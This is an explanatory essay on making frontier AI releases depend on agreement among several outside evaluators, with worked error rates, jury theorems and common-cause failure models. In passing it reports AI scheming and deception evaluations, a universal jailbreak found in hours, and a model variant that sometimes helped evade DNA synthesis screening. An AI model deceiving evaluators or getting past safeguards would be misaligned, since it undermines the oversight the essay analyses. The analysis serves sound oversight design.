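# Requiring several independent evaluators to agree before a frontier AI model is released

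## What an agreement requirement is and what it would replace

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is at most one year behind the best in existence. Before a developer deploys such a model by letting customers or the public use it, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. That decision point is a release gate. In late 2026, the developer normally decides alone, after hearing from outside testers it has invited. An agreement requirement would give outside evaluators part of the decision. The developer could release the model only after a set number of them, each judging the same question, had cleared it.

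An evaluator here is a body outside the developer that tests a model, or reviews the developer's own tests, and judges the model's risk. Much of the testing consists of dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can help someone cause serious harm. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test is a set of hard questions drawn from laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of OpenAI's current flagship model scored about 61 percent on it, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts.

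Developers do not decide whether to release a model on a score like that alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and other frontier developers, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer's staff first check whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So a model with dangerous capabilities can still be released. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical, a level above High, for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched it with those ratings on 17 November 2026.

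Whoever decides whether to release a model can make two kinds of error. A false clearance releases a model that is too dangerous, and a false hold keeps back one that is safe enough. The public bears most of the harm from a false clearance, while a false hold hurts the developer and everyone who would have put the model to good use, including defenders in cybersecurity.

A k-of-n rule requires at least k of n evaluators to clear the model. With three evaluators, a 1-of-3 rule lets any one of them approve the release, and a 3-of-3 rule, which is unanimity, lets any one of them block it. Raising k while n stays the same makes false clearances rarer and false holds more common, by an amount that depends on how often the evaluators make the same mistake. Adding evaluators does not necessarily add protection, because under a 1-of-n rule each additional evaluator gives the developer another chance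 to find a lenient one.

### Who evaluates, and who decides

Developers' own teams do most of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has separate capability assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, followed by a discussion of safeguards.

Two government bodies test models from outside the companies that develop them: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists both among the company's outside evaluators. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that their work on capability assessments and biological-misuse safeguards led to concrete improvements in its systems. In *Early lessons from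 evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, UK AISI describes a wide remit covering chemical and biological misuse, cyber offence, autonomous behaviour, effects on society and the strength of safeguards.

The private evaluators are more specialized. SecureBio tests for biological misuse. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model that covertly works against its developer. It assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, for strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research* page. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do on their own and how well developers monitor them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its largest exercise of this kind, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assesses companies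 rather than single models, and METR designed it to repeat periodically, independent of model releases.

Since November 2026 some of these groups have also worked inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

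None of these arrangements makes release depend on an outsider's agreement. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform the company's deployment decisions. OpenAI also reviews and approves what the assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. External parties review Anthropic's risk reports, but the reports contain the company's own decisions on whether to keep developing and deploying its models. The White House framework for testing is also voluntary. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that worried companies "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models."

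The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates how little formal weight an outside finding can carry. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns (organized attacks on the safeguards) confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says the model might be perfectly safe but objects that OpenAI had no obligation to listen. The episode is good evidence for that narrower point.

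### Coverage, advice and required agreement

"Several independent evaluators tested the model" can describe three quite different arrangements.

- **Coverage:** each evaluator takes a different risk.
- **Advice:** several evaluators examine the same risk, and the developer weighs what they report.
- **Required agreement:** several evaluators examine the same risk, and the developer may not release until enough of them have cleared the model.

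Only required agreement is an agreement requirement. Coverage is easy to mistake for it, because from outside both look like a row of signatures.

Suppose a biology evaluator and a cyber evaluator must both approve a model before its release. Each danger is still checked only once. If the biology evaluator overlooks the model's willingness to coach a novice through growing a pathogen, the cyber evaluator has no test that would reveal it. If the biology evaluator misses such a fault one time in ten, the chance of a miss is still one in ten after the cyber evaluator approves. Requiring both approvals therefore amounts to two separate 1-of-1 rules, one for each danger. It also has one of the drawbacks of unanimity, since either evaluator can wrongly hold the model back.

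The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this example. SecureBio tested an early variant with the separate biological filters switched off, asking it for help in evading DNA synthesis screening (the checks companies run on orders for genetic material). The variant refused 2.1 percent of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The weakness was in one layer of protection, and the model refused throughout when the full production safeguards were on. But as SecureBio points out, users can get around filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

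UK AISI meanwhile tested the same model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The test is demanding, but no result on it could have exposed the biology weakness if SecureBio had missed it.

Evaluators can also divide up the work within a single risk. All four of OpenAI's embedded assessors work on alignment, roughly the question of whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their assignments. Apollo examines whether models could covertly subvert their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing monitors may have missed. Goodfire analyses model internals. Transluce, according to *Announcing an Embedded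 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, reviews whether the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These four questions overlap somewhat, but even if all four groups were satisfied, most of the questions would have been answered by only one group.

Outside advice does provide a second opinion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on alignment evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo. The Frontier Model Forum names three functions of outside assessments. In "supplementation", the assessor adds coverage by bringing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. In "confirmation", the assessor checks the developer's own tests, and in "robustness", the assessor tests the same safety claim with different methods. Confirmation and robustness both provide a second opinion, but robustness can provide a better one. The Forum acknowledges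 that a reviewer who only reads the design of the developer's tests cannot catch errors in how the developer ran them, whereas an assessor using different methods might. The assessor's findings are not binding in any of the three functions.

Turning advice into required agreement would therefore take more than adding evaluators. The evaluators would need a single written question, narrow enough that their answers can be compared. "Is it safe on cyber?" is probably too broad: UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of cyber task. The developer would have to lose the power to release the model without the required agreement. And evaluators would have to give the yes-or-no verdicts that a k-of-n rule counts, which they mostly do not do now. In its published summary, SecureBio reported scores and refusal rates but did not declare the model fit for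 release. In its first year, UK AISI thought the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. That text is now old, but OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) still describes the purpose of outside evaluations in similar terms, as supplying additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, which an evaluator can do without giving a verdict.

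### The case for and against

One reason to require agreement is that a single evaluator can be wrong. Testers have to work to bring out a model's abilities, and UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out as much as a determined attacker might. A second team with other prompts and tools may find what the first team missed.

An evaluator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the company it judges, or some other party, instead of the public. Curi reports complaints about personal and career ties between METR's people and the labs. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline and the payment never depends on the result. A developer would presumably find it harder to win over three evaluators than one, but it is unclear how much harder, because the field's own members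 call it small and close-knit, and the developer may have the same kinds of ties to all three.

Finally, a developer can drop an evaluator or never engage it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. They want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Such shopping in effect turns any arrangement into a 1-of-n rule, and a fixed panel with a high k would prevent it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

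A drawback of requiring agreement is delay. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the launch. UK AISI's deepest tier of testing can take several weeks. Evaluators can work in parallel, but if all of them must agree, the developer has to wait for the slowest, and a late change to the model may require all of them to do more testing. (SecureBio got updated launch candidates 11 days into its assessment.) The Frontier Model Forum found few organizations able to do rigorous and secure assessments in 2025, and requiring two or three evaluators per risk would multiply the demand for them. Testing can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester said a single unpublished software vulnerability, which he would need for realistic cyber tests, costs $50,000 to $100,000.

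A strict agreement rule could hold back a safe model. Without common technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare, so two competent evaluators may disagree because their tests differ. Critics can also argue that sharing responsibility weakens it. An evaluator may be less thorough knowing that two others will assess the same model, and a developer with three clearances may feel that it is no longer responsible for safety.

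Some evaluators doubt that release is the right point to require approval. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told Axios. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. If Apollo is right, requiring three evaluators to agree before release would not have helped. Evaluators would need to judge the model before the developer uses it internally, which would still leave the choice between one evaluator and several.

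## Error rates under different voting rules

To work out the error rates of a k-of-n rule, suppose each evaluator clears a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and objects to a safe one with probability 0.1. Both these rates and the assumption that all evaluators share them are illustrative.

### Three evaluators who err independently

We first assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, meaning that if one evaluator is wrong about a dangerous model, the others are no more likely to be wrong about it.

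Under a 3-of-3 rule, a model is released only if all three evaluators clear it. All three clear a dangerous model with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 and a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule wrongly blocks a safe model with probability 0.271.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a dangerous model is released if two or three evaluators mistakenly clear it. Each of the three possible pairs of evaluators has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 of being the only two to miss the danger, for a total of 0.096. Adding the 0.008 probability that all three miss it gives a 0.104 chance of release. If each evaluator has a 0.1 probability of mistakenly objecting to a safe model, the same calculation gives a 0.028 chance that the model is blocked.

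If each of n evaluators clears a model with probability c, the probability that at least k of them clear it is the sum of C(n, j) × cʲ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j evaluators out of n. Setting c to 0.2 gives the false clearance rate. Setting c to 0.9 and subtracting the result from one gives the false hold rate.

| Rule | False clearance | False hold |
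|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0003 | 0.410 |

A 2-of-3 rule clears fewer unsafe models than a single evaluator and holds back fewer safe ones. A 3-of-3 rule makes false clearances 25 times rarer than with one evaluator, but it holds back more than a quarter of safe models. A 4-of-5 rule, which lets one evaluator dissent, makes fewer errors of both kinds than requiring three evaluators to be unanimous. However, few organizations can do this work, so five independent evaluators may be hard to find.

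One bad evaluator also affects the rules differently. Suppose one of the three clears everything, because it is captured or incompetent. Under 3-of-3, a false clearance still requires both of the others to be wrong, so the rate is 0.04. Under 2-of-3, only one of them has to be wrong, and the rate rises to 0.36, which is worse than with a single honest evaluator. An evaluator who objects to everything blocks every release under 3-of-3 and raises the false hold rate to 0.19 under 2-of-3.

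### Condorcet's jury theorem

The 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rows are instances of the first jury theorem, which Condorcet stated in 1785. Jury theorems, as Dietrich and Spiekermann define them in *Jury Theorems*, concern the probability that a majority decides correctly between two alternatives. Under Condorcet's theorem, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In the example, a single evaluator falsely clears 20 percent of dangerous models, the 2-of-3 rule clears 10 percent, and the 3-of-5 rule clears 6 percent.

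*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) lists the classical theorem's assumptions: two options, one of them objectively correct; voters with common interests and equal competence above one half; independent private information; and sincere voting. Several of these are doubtful for a release gate. Whether evaluators vote sincerely depends on their incentives, which the next section covers. The competence condition can fail because some dangers are so hard to find that most evaluators would miss them. If each of three evaluators independently misses a danger with probability 0.6, a 2-of-3 majority misses it with probability 0.648, which is worse than a single evaluator. Requiring all three to clear the model still helps, lowering the false clearance rate to 0.216.

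The theorem also doesn't describe how often a good panel will split. In the example, the three evaluators disagree on 48 percent of dangerous models and 27 percent of safe ones, even though all of them are competent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how such splits grow with the size of the panel. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet at least two advisers land on each side in about 61 percent of cases. A developer would therefore be wrong to cite a split panel as proof that evaluation is unreliable. Unanimity can also mislead, because all three evaluators may clear a dangerous model by mistake.

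### Weighing false clearances against false holds

Condorcet's theorem gives false clearances and false holds equal weight, but a release gate should not if a false clearance can do far more harm. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) addressed this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* by comparing two ways of organizing project approval. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level, which amounts to unanimity. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept it, which is a 1-of-n rule. Shopping for a lenient evaluator turns a release gate into a polyarchy, with the false clearance rate of 0.488 shown in the table.

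Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. But they had ordinary economic projects in mind, where turning down a good idea may cost about as much as funding a bad one. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), covers every k-of-n rule and shows how the best k depends on the stakes.

The best voting rule depends on the expected loss ratio, which is the chance that a model is dangerous times the loss from a false clearance, divided by the chance that it is safe times the loss from a false hold. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 cuts the false clearance rate by 0.096 and raises the false hold rate by 0.243, so the stricter rule is worthwhile when the ratio exceeds 0.243 / 0.096, or about 2.5. The general formula of Sah and Stiglitz gives the same threshold. If p is the probability that an evaluator approves a good project and r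 the probability that it approves a bad one, unanimity is the best k-of-n rule when the ratio is at least (p/r)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p)/(1 − r). Here that is (0.9/0.2)² × (0.1/0.8) = 2.53.

If 5 percent of the models that reach the gate are dangerous, a ratio of 2.5 means that a false clearance is about 48 times as bad as a false hold. If 1 percent are dangerous, it is about 250 times as bad. Either multiple is easy to believe for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. For a model whose worst likely effect is more online fraud, 2-of-3 may well be the better rule.

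Nobody will know the ratio precisely. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) suggests estimating the share of bad cases from past cases with known outcomes, but frontier AI has few of these. A rough estimate of the ratio is enough to pick a rule, at least while errors are independent, because each rule is best over a wide range. With three independent evaluators, 2-of-3 is best for ratios between about 0.07 and 2.5, and 3-of-3 is best between about 2.5 and 91. Above 91, release is not justified even if all three evaluators clear the model.

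Sah and Stiglitz also show that the best k rises as evaluators are added, but by less than the number added. At a ratio of 10, the best rule is 3-of-3 for three evaluators and 4-of-5 for five. They also show that the number of evaluations needed depends on whether evaluators work in sequence or in parallel. If three evaluators must all approve, and they work one after another and stop at the first objection, they do an average of 1.2 evaluations for a dangerous model and 2.7 for a safe one. Working in parallel, they always do three. Working in sequence takes longer, however. Three assessments in a row, each as long as SecureBio's of GPT-6.2 Astra, would take 54 days.

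Sah and Stiglitz's model assumes that evaluators want the same thing, are equally able, make errors independently and share only a yes or a no. They defend the last assumption by arguing that sharing everything an evaluator has learned is difficult or impossible. The designers of a release gate can partly choose how much evaluators share. Evaluators who write long reports could read one another's before deciding, which might lead to better decisions than counting votes alone but would make their judgments less independent.

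### When the evaluators miss the same fault

Independence is the most important of these assumptions. In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that such failures can defeat the purpose of redundant components, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 0.1 if they always fail together.

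Evaluators' errors can have shared causes. If three teams all test an early variant of a model, they will all miss a fault that the developer introduces in the final version. They will also miss whatever a public test set leaves out if they all use the same one.

The beta-factor model, a standard way to calculate the effect of shared failures, divides each component's failures into a common-cause share, called beta, and an independent remainder. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, applied it to auditing AI agents, and it also applies directly to a release gate.

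Suppose half of each evaluator's misses have a common cause (beta = 0.5). With probability 0.1, something about a dangerous model or the way it reaches the evaluators makes all of them miss the danger. In the other 0.9 of cases, they err independently, each with a miss rate of 0.111. Each evaluator's overall miss rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2, but the false clearance rate under 3-of-3 is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 0.101.

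| Rule | False clearance, independent misses | False clearance, half common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.488 | 0.368 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.104 | 0.131 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.007 | 0.101 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

If false clearances are independent, requiring three clearances instead of one cuts them by a factor of 25. With the correlation assumed here, it only roughly halves them, and if false holds remain independent, it still holds back 27 percent of safe models. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, a single clearance lowers the probability that a particular model is dangerous to 1.2 percent. Three independent clearances lower it to 0.06 percent, but three correlated ones lower it only to 0.7 percent.

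In this model, adding evaluators cannot bring the false-clearance rate below 0.1, because some faults are certain to be missed by every evaluator. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that one reviewer with different blind spots can help more than any number with the same ones. Two fully independent evaluators under a 2-of-2 rule would falsely clear 4 percent of dangerous models, compared with 10 percent for a hundred correlated evaluators. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the fully independent reviewer an ideal that none of their grades of technical separation reaches for faults that an exact mechanical check cannot settle.

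A beta of one half is close to the value of about 0.46 that Ghanem and Al-Bander infer for a panel of AI judges from seven model families, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found to be worth about two independent votes. They call the transfer from judging text to auditing "indicative, not established", and human evaluators who use their own methods may well have a lower beta. For diverse programmable electronics, they report that the safety standard IEC 61508 expects a beta between 0.005 and 0.05. Even a beta of 0.05 would roughly double the false clearance rate under 3-of-3, from 0.008 to 0.017.

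### The effective number of evaluators

The same dependence can be expressed as a correlation. For two evaluators A and B, with miss rates a and b and correlation ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

In the example, both evaluators miss with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² = 0.111. If their errors were independent, the probability would be 0.04. Dividing the difference of 0.071 by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation were 1, both would miss with probability 0.2 and the second evaluator would add nothing.

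Survey statisticians have long had a formula for how much information correlated observations contain. The average of n independent verdicts varies less than a single verdict by a factor of n. If every pair of verdicts has correlation ρ, the average varies more than that, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of evaluators is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three evaluators with a correlation of ρ = 0.44 count as about 1.6 independent evaluators, and ten count as 2.0. The limit is 1/ρ, or 2.25, however many evaluators are added.

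The effective number describes averages, but a release gate does not average the evaluators' judgments. With 1.6 independent evaluators, unanimity would give a false clearance rate of roughly 0.08 (0.2 to the power 1.6). The true rate in the example is 0.101, because unanimity helps only when at least one evaluator catches the problem, and common-cause misses make them all miss it together. The effective number alone therefore gives a somewhat too optimistic estimate for a unanimous panel of this kind.

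### Dangers that are hard for everyone to find

Evaluators can also fail together without sharing a tool, a test or a source of funds. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by different teams to the same specification, then run side by side to vote, can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Their intensity function, later called a difficulty function, gives for each input the share of all possible programs that would get it wrong. For a release gate, it would give the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator misses the danger in a particular model.

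Suppose a randomly chosen evaluator misses a given dangerous model with probability θ. Two evaluators chosen at random then both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all dangerous models, the probability that both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of θ. The failures are independent only if that variance is zero, meaning every dangerous model is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 for independent coins.

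The gap can be far wider. Suppose the evaluators work without communicating, and each misses the danger with probability 0.1 in four-fifths of dangerous models and 0.6 in the remaining fifth. The average miss rate is still 0.2, but the false clearance rate under 3-of-3 is 0.044, more than five times the 0.008 expected if their errors were independent.

Majority rule does worse, falsely clearing 15.2 percent of these dangerous models with three evaluators and 14.3 percent with five. From seven evaluators on, the rate rises, approaching 20 percent as the panel grows, because the majority of a large panel almost always misses the hard fifth. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they used hypothetical distributions. In one, they found the same pattern, with seven programs doing better than any larger number. In another, it took seventeen programs to reach the failure rate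 expected from five if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment soon showed more joint failures than independence would produce, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same for programs written by AI.

The two explanations of correlated misses imply different false clearance rates for large panels. In the beta-factor example, adding evaluators to a unanimous panel can never bring the rate below 0.1. But suppose that no danger is completely invisible and that difficulty varies smoothly from one AI model to the next. Under one such distribution, with the same average miss rate of 0.2 and the same correlation of 0.44, all n evaluators miss with probability 1/(4n + 1). Both examples give the same rate for one or two evaluators. With three evaluators, the rate is 0.101 in the beta-factor example and 0.077 under the smooth distribution. With ten, the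 rates are 0.100 and 0.024.

So a record of how often pairs of evaluators miss the same faults cannot establish how high the floor is, or whether there is one. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this point, which they credit to a critic, Taiko Toeda. They now describe their calculated floor as the highest one compatible with the pairwise figures, and say that measuring the actual floor would take panels of at least three evaluators.

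Very large panels still have limits when faults range smoothly from easy to hard to detect. Ten evaluators who must all agree would hold back 65 percent of safe models if their mistaken objections were independent. Li and Hai prove a more general limit in a mathematical model with no completely invisible faults. If errors are positively correlated on both good and bad cases, no rule based on the votes alone can reduce the combined loss from wrong approvals and wrong rejections to zero, no matter how many voters there are.

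In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in courtrooms and many expert panels because all the members see the same evidence. The same applies to three evaluators who review only the developer's own test results, however carefully each of them reasons.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a result by Littlewood and Miller that deliberately diverse designs can fail together less often than independence predicts. The same can be true of evaluators. Suppose two kinds of danger are equally common. One evaluator misses the first kind with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.3, and another has the opposite strengths. Each misses 20 percent of dangers overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, both evaluators miss the same danger only 3 percent of the time, compared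 with 4 percent if their misses were independent overall. It may therefore be worth including a slightly weaker evaluator on a panel if its methods are different.

### Choosing k when misses are correlated

Correlated misses also weaken the case for unanimity over 2-of-3. In the beta-factor example, unanimity lowers the false clearance rate by only 0.030, compared with 0.096 when misses are independent. If false holds remain independent, it still raises the false hold rate by 0.243. Unanimity therefore beats 2-of-3 only if the expected cost ratio exceeds about 8.2. With 5 percent of models dangerous, a false clearance would have to be 156 times as bad as a false hold, up from 48.

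But at that ratio neither rule is good enough. Three clearances are only 7.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (0.729 against 0.101), so a unanimous panel no longer justifies a release once the ratio passes 7.2. Two clearances and one objection are 8.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. A split vote is therefore slightly better evidence of safety than a unanimous one, because an objection shows that the shared cause has not kept every evaluator from seeing a problem. Unanimity is never the best choice. At ratios from about 0.1 to 7.4, 2-of-3 is the best of the k-of-n rules and beats holding every model, and above 7.4 it is better to hold every model.

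This result holds only if evaluators share the causes of their misses but not of their mistaken objections. If half of the mistaken objections also have a common cause, perhaps because all three evaluators misread the same alarming test result, unanimity beats 2-of-3 from a ratio of about 4.5 and remains the best choice up to about 8. Li and Hai's analysis of the general case shows that overwhelming approval can be a warning sign when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Before choosing unanimity, a regulator would therefore want to know how the evaluators' mistaken objections are related, as well as their misses.

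Li and Hai also tested how much such refinements matter in practice. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking whether a program is correct. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and used them to choose k for the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing k according to the costs while assuming independence reduced the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlation reduced it further, to 50.77, and changed the chosen k in about 41 percent of cases.

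Most of the gain thus came from taking the costs into account. But Li and Hai tested only cost ratios between 0.25 and 4, on tasks where a wrong approval does no lasting harm. They put deployment gates and safety reviews among the cases where the ratio is much greater than one. In the worked example, correlation matters more as the ratio rises. At a ratio of 1, the best rule is 2-of-3 with or without correlation. At a ratio of 10, three clearances are more than enough to justify a release if they are independent but not enough if they are correlated, and changing k does not fix this. Three clearances would be enough again if the common-cause share fell from a half to a twentieth.

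## How evaluators and developers behave when several approvals are needed

The error rates calculated so far assume that an evaluator on a panel of three works as hard and votes as honestly as it would alone. Economic models of committees often drop this assumption. When others vote too, an evaluator's work is less likely to decide the outcome, so it may work less or trust its own findings less. Developers also adapt. They can often choose who judges a model and may try to win the judges over.

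### How much work each evaluator does

Persico's *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004) models committees whose identical members pay for information before they vote. Every member benefits from a good decision, no matter who paid for the information behind it, so members gather less information than would be best for the group.

The three evaluators in the previous section show how weak the incentive to test can become. A lone evaluator that tests every model, rather than clearing them all untested, stops 80 percent of the dangerous ones. If two others also test, its testing stops an additional 25.6 percent of dangerous models under a 2-of-3 rule and only 3.2 percent under a 3-of-3 rule, where at least one of the others would nearly always have blocked the model anyway.

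Persico found that unanimity, or any rule that needs a large majority to overturn the status quo, can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. For a model awaiting release, the status quo is not releasing it. If all three evaluators must approve, one evaluator's test affects the decision only when the other two have approved the model. If the test is so unreliable that a warning from it would not outweigh those two approvals, the evaluator has no reason to pay for it. Persico's condition does not depend on the cost of information, so making tests cheaper does not lower the accuracy they need.

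If one careful evaluator misses 20 percent of dangerous models, three less careful evaluators who must all approve a release will still stop more of them, as long as their errors are independent and each misses less than 58 percent. If half of their misses have a common cause, that threshold falls to 38 percent. If only two of the three must approve, the threshold is 29 percent even with independent errors, although evaluators have more reason to make an effort under that rule.

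Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised a similar worry about US nuclear facilities, where experts wanted more guards after the September 2001 attacks. He gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security. One is the common-cause failure already discussed. Another is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are on watch. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show the effects of such behaviour, but not how common it is among real guards.

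The developer might overcompensate by cutting its own testing because a panel will check the model later. If half of the evaluators' misses share a cause, requiring three clearances roughly halves the number of dangerous models released. That benefit disappears if the developer then submits twice as many dangerous models.

A panel can also give evaluators a reason to work harder, because it makes their mistakes visible. If errors are independent and one evaluator misses a danger, at least one of the other two catches it 96 percent of the time. An evaluator that skipped its tests would soon look careless, provided somebody publishes the verdicts and establishes who was right. If half of the misses share a cause, the chance that another evaluator catches the danger drops to 49 percent.

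Members who want different things may also work harder. Zhao's *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (2018) found that a more polarized committee acquires more information. A designer who can choose both the members and the voting rule picks unanimity, with a moderate member who casts the decisive vote and others who strongly oppose that member's leaning and provide the information. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, found that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Their committee keeps collecting information until enough members vote for one option, so a high threshold lets a careful member prolong the inquiry. In Persico's model, by contrast, each member has to buy their own information. A high k may therefore encourage testing when the evaluators share one programme of work and discourage it when each pays for separate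 tests. Separate tests protect better against common-cause failures, so a regulator may have to pay for them directly.

### Clearing a model despite an alarm

An evaluator might not vote according to its own test results. The best-known model of this problem is about juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) assumed that jurors care only about reaching the right verdict and reason carefully about when their votes matter. According to Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), they found that under unanimity it is never an equilibrium for every juror to vote on their own impression of the evidence. Unanimity then leads to more convictions of the innocent and more acquittals of the guilty than other rules do.

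On a jury of twelve, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. A juror with doubts should therefore consider how likely guilt would be if eleven others had seen evidence of it. If guilt would then seem very likely, the juror votes to convict. But if every juror reasons this way, the eleven votes contain less evidence than they appear to, and the jury may convict someone several jurors privately thought innocent.

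When release requires unanimous approval, releasing a model corresponds to convicting a defendant. A false clearance corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant, and a false hold to acquitting a guilty one. Strategic voting produces a higher false clearance rate than honest voting, even though unanimity was supposed to reduce that error.

Suppose three evaluators make independent errors and all accept an expected loss ratio of 1, meaning that releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one matter equally after each is weighted by its likelihood. One evaluator gets an alarming test result. If the other two have honestly voted to clear the model, the three results together are 2.53 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Releasing the model is then the better choice, so the evaluator should ignore its alarming result.

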